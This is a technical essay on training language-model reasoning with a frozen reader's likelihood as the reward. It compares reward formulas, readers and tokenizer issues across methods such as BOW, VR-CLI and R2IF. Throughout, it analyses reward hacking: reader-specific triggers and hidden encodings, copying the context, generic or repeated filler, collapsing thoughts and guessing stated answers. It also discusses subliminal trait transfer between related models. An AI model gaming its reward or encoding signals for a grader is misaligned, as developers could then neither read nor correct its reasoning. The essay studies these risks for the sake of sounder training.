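BOW hardly changes general ability, but its effect on ambiguity is much larger, as intended. It's less clear how much of that effect comes from hiding the context from the reader, because BOW and IGR also differ in their reward formulas, and BOW's prompt explicitly asks for a neutral description of the possible words. With the Qwen policy, they also use different readers. The Llama comparison is cleaner because both methods use the same reader. There, BOW-Core leads IGR by 1.3 points on the ten tests and reduces a word to a single meaning far less often. A run of BOW that changed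 only the reader's access to the context would show how much hiding it matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

Shen and colleagues tried other readers for BOW-Core with the Qwen policy. The average score was 69.72 with the usual Llama reader, 0.87 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.27 points higher with a Llama model of only 1 billion parameters. Keeping the usual reader but lowering the temperature to 2 and counting only the top 50 tokens raised the average by 1.20 points. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of reader. That seems fair for average scores, but the changes are about as large as the differences between most of the methods, and scores on single tests moved by up to 6.5 points. Because each change also involved training a new policy, we can't tell from these runs whether thoughts written for one reader help another.

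The team had human judges compare thoughts from four Qwen models on 150 contexts, with ties allowed. The judges preferred BOW-Reg for comprehensive reasoning about the next word in 83% of cases, BOW-Core in 52%, the original model in 48% and the binary-reward model in 25%. When they chose the description that best matched the word they expected, BOW-Core led with 81% and BOW-Reg came last with 41%. So BOW-Reg's thoughts cover more possibilities but name the likely word less often than BOW-Core's. The judges could apparently follow the text, which is evidence against gibberish, but they saw the original context and didn't have to predict the word from the thought alone, as the reader model does.

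Another experiment tested how well the frozen reader could pick the right next word from a thought. The team converted five of the benchmarks to this format and used the same kind of prompt as in training. Averaged over the five, BOW-Reg scored 77.7% with the Qwen policy and 76.6% with Llama. For the binary-reward models, the team removed the final answers but kept the reasoning before them, and the scores were 78.6% and 75.3%. These models had never trained with this reader, yet their thoughts helped it about as much. This suggests that BOW-Reg hadn't found strong reader-specific triggers, at least in such a short run. The evidence is only indirect, because Shen and colleagues didn't test for encodings, for instance by giving the trained thoughts to a held-out reader or rewording them.

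In the published examples, a policy can also easily get around the missing context. Both BOW models typically begin by quoting the whole passage, a single sentence in these examples, and then discuss what might follow. The reader can predict from the quotation and make little use of the discussion. Shen and colleagues allow this because they want thoughts to be self-contained. As a result, hiding the context forces a policy to select and explain only when the context is too long to repeat.

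For the Qwen policy, one pass through the data on Nvidia H200 chips took about 24 GPU-hours with the binary reward, 36 with BOW-Core and 48 with BOW-Reg. BOW-Core takes longer than the binary reward because the reader has to process every thought, and BOW-Reg takes longer still because the reader also makes a prediction from each context. A frozen reader's prediction from a given context never changes, so developers who train repeatedly on the same data could store those predictions and save some of that time.

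### Passing thoughts between different tokenizers

A Qwen policy and a Llama reader split text into tokens differently and use different numbers for those tokens. The software therefore has to turn the policy's tokens back into plain text, which the reader's tokenizer splits again.

Converting the policy's thoughts to text closes some channels between the two models. The policy can't pass on its internal vectors or any special tokens that exist only in its own vocabulary. At most, a special token arrives as ordinary characters, and the developer should make sure that the reader's tokenizer doesn't treat these as one of its own control tokens. Conversion also removes differences in how the policy splits words. The policy could write "cat" as one token or as three separate letters, and a reader that received the original tokens might respond differently to the two, but both become the same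 text. Developers can get the same protection by converting thoughts to text even when both models share a tokenizer. Odd wording, unusual punctuation and Base64 still get through.

The split between prompt and target also matters, because a prompt that ends inside a token can make the correct continuation look unlikely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin" and found that it assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. The model had learned "processing" as a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" indicated that some other letter would follow. Ending an English prompt after a whole word, with no trailing space, mostly avoids this problem. In Chinese, however, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer, and German compounds and code cause similar problems.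 When Qwen3-32B had to repeat Chinese sentences from such a boundary, the log-probability of the correct next token dropped by about 7.5 on average, which means the probability fell by a factor of roughly 1,800 if the logarithms are natural. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

An error of this size could outweigh a likelihood gain of 2 or 3 nats. If the same words always separate the thought from the target, the error should be similar for every thought in a group and largely cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. BOW's prompt has such a buffer, the label "Next Word:". Without one, a policy could earn reward just by changing where its last word ends. The no-thought prediction should have the same buffer, or the gain will include the effect of different token boundaries.

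*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) states that this bias is avoided only when splitting the prompt and the target separately produces the same tokens as splitting the joined text. When the tokens differ, *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) splits the joined text and scores the shortest run of final tokens that contains the whole target, which may include a few characters of the prompt.

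Comparing two models token by token is harder when their vocabularies differ. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example "111+11=12". Llama 3 will never continue it with a separate "2", because "122" is a single token in its vocabulary, whereas a model that works with single characters would write the digits one at a time. The paper presents an exact conversion between such vocabularies, which is slow in the general case, and a faster approximation. The likelihood gain requires neither, because the reader can score the target in its own tokens. A developer would need one of these methods for a reward or penalty that compares the policy's and the reader's probabilities for each token.

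### Which tasks suit each choice

Hiding the context suits tasks where the thought has to stand alone, such as a briefing for someone who won't see the source material. It also suits passages with several plausible continuations, where BOW did best. Markovian Transformers, another training method, also hides the question from the model that predicts the answer.

If the reader sees only the thought, then with a long context the thought has to summarize as well as argue. A low reward may only mean that it left out a name or a date, and a length limit encourages shorthand. For predicting the next chapter of a novel, it makes more sense to show the reader the story so far, as VR-CLI does. The thought can then focus on what the reader would otherwise miss, though a short cue may be enough to make the reader favor the right continuation.

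Showing the reader the context also provides some protection against invented evidence. Suppose a thought about Mary claims that the passage mentions her nursing degree. A reader without the passage cannot check this, so the claim earns reward whenever the next word is "nurse". If the reader sees the passage, it may detect that no degree is mentioned, though the reward penalizes the invention only if this lowers the probability of "nurse". This favours showing the context for questions about documents, where an accurate account of the evidence matters as much as the answer.

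There is less reason to prefer either arrangement for short mathematics problems. The policy can easily copy the question into its thought, and stating an answer raises the reward whether or not the reader has the question. A reader that has the question may give less weight to an obviously wrong answer, such as an odd number for 47 × 86, but it can rarely check a long calculation in one pass.

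## Turning the reader's probabilities into a reward

A frozen reader assigns a probability to every token of the target, but training needs a single number for each thought. Most formulas in use rank thoughts in the same order. They differ in how much they reward good thoughts and penalize bad ones, which affects what the policy learns to write.

### From token probabilities to one number

The simplest reward is $p_\phi(y \mid x, z)$, the probability that the reader would produce the whole target exactly if it sampled one answer. BOW uses a version of this reward for a single token. The alternative is the logarithm of this probability. A thought that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the first reward but 2.3 nats to the second.

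With long targets, the plain probability stops being usable. If a reader gives the tokens of a 300-token proof an average log-probability of −1.29, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-168}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A developer can average over the tokens instead, using either their log-probabilities or their probabilities:

$$r_{\text{avg-log}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{avg-prob}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t p_\phi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

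The two averages can rank thoughts differently. Suppose a target has two tokens. After one thought the reader gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and after another it gives both 0.4. The average probability is higher for the first thought (0.45 against 0.40), even though the second token gets almost no probability. The average log-probability is much higher for the second thought (−0.92 against −3.51). If the second token is a number that determines whether the answer is right, the logarithm is the better choice.

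Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, $\text{PPL} = e^{-r_{\text{avg-log}}}$. A perplexity of 12 means that the reader is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The relative drop in perplexity, in percent, is

$$I(z) = 100\left[1 - \frac{\text{PPL}_\phi(y \mid x, z)}{\text{PPL}_\phi(y \mid x)}\right] = 100\left[1 - e^{-g/|y|}\right]$$

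where $g$ is the likelihood gain for the whole target. If a thought lowers the perplexity of a passage from 12.0 to 11.4, the drop is 5%. This is a gain of ln(12.0/11.4), or 0.051 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to about 51 nats, so the passage as a whole has become roughly $10^{22}$ times as probable. Small percentages can therefore represent large likelihood gains when the target is long.

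Finally, a developer can set thresholds and pay a fixed reward for each band of improvement.

### Three thoughts for one prompt

Suppose the reader gives a one-token target a probability of 0.05 without a thought, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02 after three different thoughts. The likelihood gains are 2.48, 1.79 and −0.92 nats. Their mean is 1.12 and their standard deviation is 1.47, so GRPO assigns advantages of about 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39.

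The no-thought baseline cancels here, as in any GRPO group. Without it, the rewards would be −0.51, −1.20 and −3.91, each 3.00 lower than the corresponding gain, but the advantages would be the same. Averaging over tokens doesn't change the advantages either, because all three thoughts have the same target and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any common factor.

Other formulas give different advantages:

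| Reward | Thought reaching 0.60 | Thought reaching 0.30 | Thought reaching 0.02 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-probability or likelihood gain | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Probability | 1.24 | −0.03 | −1.21 |
| Relative drop in perplexity | 0.74 | 0.67 | −1.41 |
| 1 for any positive gain, otherwise 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

The middle thought made the target six times as likely, but its probability of 0.30 is just below the group's average, so the probability reward slightly discourages it. The relative drop in perplexity gives the two helpful thoughts nearly the same reward. In that formula, the baseline is a multiplier instead of a subtracted term. It cancels in GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, but not in a method that only subtracts the group mean.

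The baseline matters when the reward has a threshold. RLP gives an example of four thoughts that all made prediction worse. A reward of 1 for any positive gain and 0 otherwise would give all four 0, so training would change nothing. The baseline also matters when a developer compares thoughts across prompts. A thought that raises the target's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 gains 0.05 nats, while one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.30 gains 1.79 nats, even though the first leaves the target far more likely.

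### Probability against log-probability

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* reports the broadest test of this choice. The team trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on two sets of math problems with short answers and two datasets with long answers, one of proofs and one of general instructions. In all these runs, the policy itself does the scoring and an additional gradient term trains it on the reference answer, so only some of the results should carry over to a frozen reader.

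The table gives the Llama results for MATH (a set of competition problems) and for the proofs. "Top answer" is the percentage correct when the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" is the percentage correct when it draws tokens at random from its distribution. Thought length is in tokens and includes formatting.

| Training | MATH, top answer | MATH, sampled | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, thought length |
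|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitating answers, no thoughts | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

For short answers, rewarding probability or log-probability makes little difference to the model's top answer. When answers were sampled, however, training on log-probability led to scores 7 to 11 points lower than training on probability, for both models and both sets of problems. The team attributes this to the logarithmic reward penalizing confident errors severely, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This gives good perplexity but more wrong samples.

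For long answers, the Llama model learned nothing about proofs when the reward was the plain probability. Log-probability worked as well as imitation, but mainly because the policy stopped thinking. Its thoughts shrank to between 5 and 17 tokens across the four long-answer runs. In the untrained models, longer thoughts tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so training initially rewarded shortening them. Penalties for short thoughts or for moving away from the original model kept the thoughts long but made the results worse. The team concludes that log-probability is the only tested reward that works in every setting. That is fair for predicting answers, but the long-answer runs had almost no reasoning left to evaluate.

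The JEPO reward takes the logarithm of the average probability across the group of thoughts instead of scoring each thought separately. It did about as well as plain log-probability.

A frozen reader doesn't learn the answers, so the policy can't compensate for missing thoughts by training the reader to do without them. But if long thoughts distract the reader, their gain is negative, and an empty thought with a gain of zero still scores higher. Whether the policy keeps writing thoughts probably depends on how often its early attempts help.

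### VR-CLI and the next chapter of a book

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used a frozen reader to train thoughts on very long targets. Their reward is called VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement). The policy reads information about a novel, reasons about it and finishes with a plan for the next chapter. A frozen story generator then receives the same information plus the plan, and the reward depends on how much the plan lowers the generator's perplexity on the novelist's actual chapter.

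The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M or its 3-billion-parameter counterpart, and the reader is a frozen copy of the policy's starting weights. GRPO's KL penalty already requires that copy, so the reader takes up no extra memory. The story information consists of a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published from 2024 onwards, to limit the chance that the models had already been trained on them. Chapters from 22 of the books provided 1,004 training examples, and they set aside four books for validation and four for testing.

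The improvement $I$ is the relative drop in perplexity defined above, in percent, and the reward has four levels:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & I < 0.05 \\ 0.5 & 0.05 \le I < 1 \\ 0.9 & 1 \le I < 2 \\ 1 & I \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

The lowest threshold is 0.05%. For a training chapter of average length (2,453 tokens), the three thresholds correspond to likelihood gains of roughly 1.2, 25 and 50 nats. Gurung and Lapata set the first threshold low because large improvements were rare early in training. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the real chapter slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%.

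Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a group containing only rewards of 0 and 0.5 gets exactly the same advantages as if the 0.5s were 1s. The sizes of the steps between reward levels matter only when a group contains at least three levels.

After training, the 7B model's average improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction. Without training, it had ranged from −0.33% to 0.68%. For a test chapter of average length, 1.68% is about 50 nats, so the effect on the whole chapter is large even though each token becomes only slightly more predictable. The 3B model learned much less, and its trained plans still made chapters harder to predict in three of the four genres. The 7B model's thoughts didn't collapse, and its average reasoning trace went from 777 words to 796.

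Gurung and Lapata then had the generator write chapters from the plans and recruited people who work in creative writing to judge 20 pairs of chapters for each comparison. The judges preferred chapters based on trained plans in 13 pairs, preferred chapters written without a plan in four, and had no preference in three. The paper reports a 76.5% preference, which excludes the ties. The comparison with untrained plans isolates the effect of training, and there trained plans won 11 pairs, lost six and tied three, which could easily be chance. Trained plans won 18 of 20 pairs against a model fine-tuned directly on chapters, but that model's text was full of repetition.

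Across 60 comparisons at 7B, the drop in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with the judges' preferences. This supports using likelihood as a rough guide to quality, though a plan can score well and still read badly. The paper includes two traces for a chapter of a novel set in a home for unwed mothers. The untrained model's plan describes, scene by scene, the girls casting a spell on a doctor, and improves perplexity by 1.50%. The trained model's closing plan mentions the spell, jumps to the end of the book and repeats "The chapter ends with a sense of closure" four times. The trained model's trace improves perplexity more, by 2.58%, and would earn the top reward.

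Copying may explain some of the improvement. In the 7B model's traces, the share of three-word sequences that didn't occur in the story information fell from 61% before training to 30% after. The generator already had all that information, so the copied passages could help only by drawing its attention to the parts that mattered. That is a legitimate use of a plan, but it is closer to selecting quotations than to working out what should happen next.

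### Subtracting what helps any chapter

The same group returned to the problem in December 2025. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, a paper mainly about shortening reasoning, report that VR-CLI led policies to repeat generic writing advice. They subtract part of the improvement that the same plan produces for a random chapter $y^r$ from another book:

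$$R_{\text{contr}} = I(x, y, z) - 0.5\, I(x, y^r, z)$$

Suppose a generic plan lowers the perplexity of any chapter by 1%, and a specific plan lowers that of the right chapter by 0.6% and has no effect on others. If the reward were the unmodified improvement, the generic plan would score higher. Under the new formula, the generic plan scores 0.5 and the specific one 0.6. All plans in a GRPO group are scored with the same random chapter, so an easy or difficult chapter doesn't distort the comparison between them.

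The ratio of distinct words to total words in the final plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136, and the printed examples are more specific. In a new round of human comparisons, chapters from the policy trained this way did best, ahead of the untrained model and several methods for compressing reasoning. Gurung and colleagues didn't have the judges compare chapters produced with the old and new rewards, so the gain in variety is clearer than any gain in quality.

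The subtraction also reduces the reward for triggers that raise the reader's probabilities for novelistic prose in general, but not for triggers that raise them only for the right chapter. A policy can also earn reward by making the other book's chapter less likely, even if that doesn't improve the plan.

### Counting a student's successes

Instead of measuring the target's probability, a developer can have the second model continue from the thought several times and count how often it succeeds. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, do this for function calling, in which a model turns a request into a call to an outside tool such as a weather service. Part of their reward is

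$$r(z) = v(z) - v_{\text{base}}$$

where $v(z)$ is the success rate of a student model over five continuations of the policy's reasoning, and $v_{\text{base}}$ is the student's own success rate, computed in advance. The student is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned beforehand to follow its reasoning more faithfully. The rest of the reward depends on whether the policy's own call is correct and whether its reasoning explains each argument of the call.

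If success means reproducing the target exactly, the success rate is a noisy estimate of the probability reward. With five samples, it can only be a multiple of 0.2. In the three-thought example, the thought that reaches 0.30 would tie with or beat the one that reaches 0.60 about a quarter of the time. The thought that reaches 0.02 would usually score zero. Scoring the target directly avoids this noise and requires no generation.

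Sampling an output and checking it has an advantage when there are many correct outputs, because a checker can accept both "0.5" and "1/2", whereas a likelihood reward favours whichever form the reference uses. VR-CLI couldn't use this approach because there is no such checker for a book chapter.

Cheng and colleagues also show how the signal can disappear. On requests that needed a tool, two Qwen models they considered as students succeeded less than 1% of the time because they usually did not call one, so nearly every thought would have received the same score. The Llama student succeeded 54% of the time, and increasing its samples from five to ten left the ranking of examples largely unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94.

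Removing the student's part of the reward lowered accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, from 72.2% to 68.4% for a Llama policy and from 72.1% to 71.8% for a larger Qwen policy. Including that part made each training step 11% longer for Llama and 3% longer for Qwen. The reasoning became more useful to the student, but not reliably. On the leaderboard, the untrained Llama policy's reasoning lowered the student's success rate by 20 percentage points from its baseline, while the trained policy's reasoning raised it by 5. On a second benchmark, ACEBench, the trained policy's reasoning still lowered the student's success rate by 28 points.

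### What each reward pays for a stated answer

The table below applies each reward to the earlier example of a stated answer, which assumed that a correct statement raises the target's probability from 0.05 to 0.99 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.001. The second column shows how often a guess must be right for stating it to earn a higher average reward than writing nothing. The third shows how much more reward a correct stated answer earns than reasoning that raises the probability to 0.60.

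| Reward | Guess pays if right at least | Extra reward for stating the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability | 5% of the time | 0.39 |
| Sampled success rate | 5% of the time | 0.39 on average |
| Likelihood gain | 57% of the time | 0.50 nats |
| Relative drop in perplexity | 98% of the time | 3.3 percentage points |
| VR-CLI's four levels | any chance at all | 0 |

The probability reward and the sampled success rate encourage guessing, because a wrong guess lowers the reward only slightly when the target was already unlikely. Taking the logarithm of the probability penalizes wrong guesses heavily. For a one-token target, the relative drop in perplexity penalizes them even more, because perplexity can rise twentyfold or more but can't fall by more than 100%. For long targets with small changes per token, it behaves much like the average log-probability.

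VR-CLI's reward levels encourage guessing, because a wrong guess earns 0, the same as writing nothing. But once the reasoning has taken the reader past the top threshold, stating the answer earns nothing more. Of the reward forms here, only a threshold removes the incentive to add the answer to reasoning that already works. A bare correct answer still earns the same reward as that reasoning. To reward only the steps, a developer would have to remove the stated answer before the reader sees the thought.

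## Choosing the reader

A frozen reader gives higher scores to thoughts it can use, so the choice of reader partly determines what kind of thoughts the policy learns to write. The reader can be a frozen copy of the policy, a smaller model, a stronger one, a model from another family, or several models together.

The choice of reader also affects how much compute training takes. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on one. A policy with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 56 billion operations on each token of a thought, 14 billion to write it and 42 billion to train on it. A reader with 1 billion parameters adds about 4% to this, a reader of the policy's own size 25%, and a reader with 70 billion parameters 250%. These figures leave out the prompt and the target. In practice, a small reader adds even less time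 than these percentages suggest, because scoring text is faster than generating it.

### A frozen copy of the policy

The copy can read whatever the policy could read when training began, and it splits text into the same tokens. As in VR-CLI, it may need no extra memory. The policy's early thoughts also resemble text the copy might have generated, so their style is unlikely to confuse it.

The drawback of using a frozen copy of the policy as the reader is that both models start with the same quirks. Suppose earlier training left both with a habit of writing "as expected" before round numbers and predicting round numbers after it. The policy already writes the phrase and the copy already responds to it, so training doesn't have to find this trigger by chance. An unrelated reader would be less likely to share the habit. The two models also make the same inferences. If the copy can follow a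 step without an explanation, the policy's score doesn't fall when it leaves the explanation out, even if other readers would need it.

No published experiment measures how much this matters for thoughts trained with a frozen reader. The closest evidence comes from giving one model's reasoning to another.

### How much weak models gain from others' reasoning

A smaller reader takes little compute to run, and it can't easily supply steps that the policy skips. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how well small models can use reasoning from more capable ones. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The small models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B.

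For each piece of reasoning that led to a correct answer, the team cut the text after every third sentence. A weak model received the problem and the text up to the cut, continued for up to 1,024 tokens and gave an answer. The main score, called first-order transfer utility, is its average accuracy over the whole length of the reasoning:

$$\text{TU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

Here $\mu_T(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy after they see the first $x$ percent of model $T$'s reasoning, and $X$ is the set of points 2%, 4% and so on up to 100%. A text scores 0.25 if a weak model succeeds only in the last quarter, and about 0.75 if it succeeds from the end of the first quarter onwards.

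A second-order score measures how widely the points of first success are spread, and is meant to penalize reasoning that delivers all its useful information at once. But the team computes the spread across all of a model's texts, so a model can score well even if each text puts all its useful information in one sentence, as long as the position of that sentence varies from text to text.

The table shows the main score on mathematics for seven of the 12 models. The last column includes only beginnings where the correct answer has not yet appeared. Accuracy is the writer's average over all three subjects.

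| Writer | Accuracy | Transfer utility | Before the answer appears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 0.600 | 0.431 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 0.577 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 0.549 | 0.507 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 0.528 | 0.554 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 0.401 | 0.376 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 0.347 | 0.299 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 0.342 | 0.346 |

GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems, yet its reasoning was among the least useful to the weak models. Across all models and subjects, transfer utility correlated at −0.39 with the writer's accuracy and at 0.68 with the length of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, rank first and third for transfer overall. Strong models can evidently write reasoning that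 weak ones can use. However, Kimi's lead on mathematics depends heavily on answers stated in its reasoning, and it falls to sixth place without them.

Reasoning that helped Phi was also easier for it to check, at least in mathematics. When the team planted errors in the reasoning, the rank correlation between a writer's transfer utility and the precision of Phi's error reports was 0.90. On science questions, no such relationship remained after the team controlled for length. A small model can check a line of algebra from the text alone, but it may lack the facts to check a claim about chemistry. A small reader is therefore a better judge of explicit derivations than of reasoning that depends on specialist knowledge.

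A frozen reader's task is harder than these weak models' task was, because it must score the target immediately, without first writing 1,024 tokens of its own. Transfer utility counts all of the weak model's correct answers, including those it could have reached alone, whereas the likelihood gain subtracts the reader's baseline likelihood.

### Compressed reasoning and strong readers

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared weak and strong recipient models on 80 competition-level mathematics problems. Each recipient was given another model's reasoning, but not the final answer that followed it, and had to answer in a single call with its own reasoning mode switched off.

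Every recipient given reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as accurate as the model that wrote it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the most compressed reasoning, which leaves out routine steps. Strong recipients still nearly matched Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones fell further short, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Even these two did much better with Astra's reasoning than without help. Sometimes the reasoning stated the correct answer and the recipient still gave a different one.

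General ability doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are about equally accurate when they reason for themselves, but they recovered different amounts from Astra's reasoning. Luo and colleagues point out that the writers' texts differed in correctness, content and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate compression as the cause. As a cleaner test, they propose writing out the missing steps in Astra's reasoning. If compression is the problem, this should help weak recipients and make little difference to strong ones.

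Roytburg and colleagues also tried stronger readers on 151 mathematics problems. With Phi, transfer utility ranged from 0.49 for the least helpful writer to 0.75 for the most helpful. With Llama-3.3-70B it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and with Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to reason, from 0.83 to 0.98. The stronger readers' rankings of the writers were similar to Phi's, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.74, but Qwen3-4B succeeded so often that the choice of writer made less difference.

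### What weak and strong readers can reward

An invented example shows what this means for training. The policy writes three thoughts about a problem. The first gives the steps very tersely, the second gives them in full, and the third states only the correct answer. Without a thought, a weak reader gives the target a probability of 0.02, a middling reader 0.05 and a strong reader 0.80. The table gives the probability after each thought, with the likelihood gain in nats in brackets.

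| Thought | Weak reader | Middling reader | Strong reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terse steps | 0.02 (0.00) | 0.20 (1.39) | 0.96 (0.18) |
| Full steps | 0.10 (1.61) | 0.60 (2.48) | 0.97 (0.19) |
| Stated answer | 0.95 (3.86) | 0.97 (2.97) | 0.99 (0.21) |

The terse steps don't help the weak reader predict the answer, however sound they are. The full steps help somewhat, but the reader can't combine them well enough to predict the answer with confidence, so stating the answer scores 2.25 nats higher. With an even weaker reader, the full steps wouldn't help either, and only stating the answer would raise the score. A weak reader therefore encourages plain explanations only on problems where it can follow them.

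The strong reader has the opposite problem. It can already predict the target and fill in whatever the terse version omits, so writing the steps out in full raises the score by only 0.01 nats. A slight change of wording could change the score by more than that, and GRPO would amplify the noise. If thought length is limited or penalized, training is likely to favor the terse version.

A reader of middling ability gives the clearest signal, because it can reach the answer only with the reasoning steps. Which models are middling depends on the task, so a model with 7 billion parameters may be a strong reader for school arithmetic and a weak one for research mathematics. As the policy learns harder problems during training, a reader that was suitable at first can become too weak.

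Before training, a developer can check whether a reader is suitable using a few hundred problems with good written solutions, with the final answers removed from the solutions. A suitable reader should give the target a low probability without the solution, a much higher one with it, and something in between when every second step is missing. Cheng and colleagues did a simpler version of this check when they compared possible students for R2IF and rejected two that almost never succeeded. If the reader is strong, the developer can also drop training examples whose targets the reader already predicts well.

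The choice of reader may matter less for a policy's general ability. BOW's average benchmark score hardly changed when its developers replaced the reader, even with a 1-billion-parameter model. But that experiment didn't measure how explicit the thoughts were.

### Readers from other families

Using a model from another family as the reader should remove some of the reward for quirks that the policy shares with a copy of itself. It requires keeping a second model in memory and converting between tokenizers. The reader may also penalize a style that people find clear if that style was rare in its training data.

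*CoT-X* (2025) gives the largest comparison of model pairs. It uses 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams and eight models, four from the DeepSeek-R1 series and four from Qwen3, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote reasoning for all eight, including itself, which makes 64 pairs. Qwen3-32B summarized the reasoning, or the software truncated it, to a limit between 64 and 1,024 tokens before the answering model saw it.

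Transfer was strongest within each family. Between families, DeepSeek-R1 reasoning worked better for Qwen3 models than Qwen3 reasoning did for DeepSeek-R1 models. This difference may have little to do with the reasoning, because the study measures transfer by final-answer accuracy and the Qwen3 models are much better at the exam. Working alone, Qwen3-8B beats DeepSeek-R1-7B by more than 40 percentage points. The smallest DeepSeek model scores 13.9% on the Japanese questions, below the 20% expected from guessing.

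The advantage within the DeepSeek series is harder to explain this way. If DeepSeek models really do better with each other's reasoning than with that of the more accurate Qwen3 models, then familiarity must help somewhat.

Summaries helped most when the answering model was small or came from the other family. At the 64-token limit, average accuracy was 52% with summaries, compared with 37% when the text was simply cut off. *CoT-X* attributes part of the benefit to the summarizer rewriting the reasoning in a more neutral form. That is plausible, but the summarizer, Qwen3-32B, scores about 80% on the exam by itself, so it may also have repaired or completed weak reasoning.

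Roytburg and colleagues found a smaller family effect without a summarizer. When they replaced Phi with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, transfer utility on mathematics rose by 0.33 for the four writers they classed as Qwen-based and by 0.24 for the other eight. On science questions, the increases were 0.17 and 0.13. The 0.09 gap on mathematics is noticeable but smaller than the 0.26 difference between the best and worst writers under Phi, so how a model writes seems to matter more than whether the reader is related to it.

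Brand names also don't reliably show whether two models are related. DeepSeek made its R1 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning older Qwen models on reasoning from the full-sized R1, so the pairs that count as cross-family in *CoT-X* are probably distantly related. Nvidia also built OpenReasoning-32B, one of the eight "other" writers in the comparison above, from a Qwen model. A developer who wants an unrelated reader has to check which base model it started from and, as far as possible, whose outputs it was trained on.

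### What subliminal learning says about related models

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that related models can pass on traits through text that seems to have nothing to do with those traits. In one experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, another copy of the same original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the writer and the student came from different base models.

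This result is weaker evidence against using a copy of the policy as the reader than it looks, because the signal passed through training. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards imitating the first model's outputs moves the second's weights towards the first's, or at least not away from them, whatever the text is about. A frozen reader never takes such a step. The researchers also put the number sequences in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them, and the preference did not appear, which suggests that a shared starting point doesn't let a model pick up such signals just by reading.

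That is only partly reassuring, because nobody had selected the numbers for their effect on a reader. Reinforcement learning repeatedly favours text that changes the reader's predictions, so it could find patterns that a passive test would miss. The training channel also reopens if a developer later fine-tunes a model from the same ancestor on the policy's thoughts. Shared ancestry therefore matters more for someone who plans to reuse the thoughts as training data than for someone who only needs a reader.

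### Combining several readers

Using several readers can reduce the reward for a trigger that works on only one of them, as the earlier example with readers A and B showed. Scoring every thought with every reader takes the computing time of all of them combined. The developer can instead draw one reader at random for each prompt and use it for every thought in the group, which requires memory for all the readers but computing time for only one. On average, this favours the same thoughts as giving every reader equal weight.

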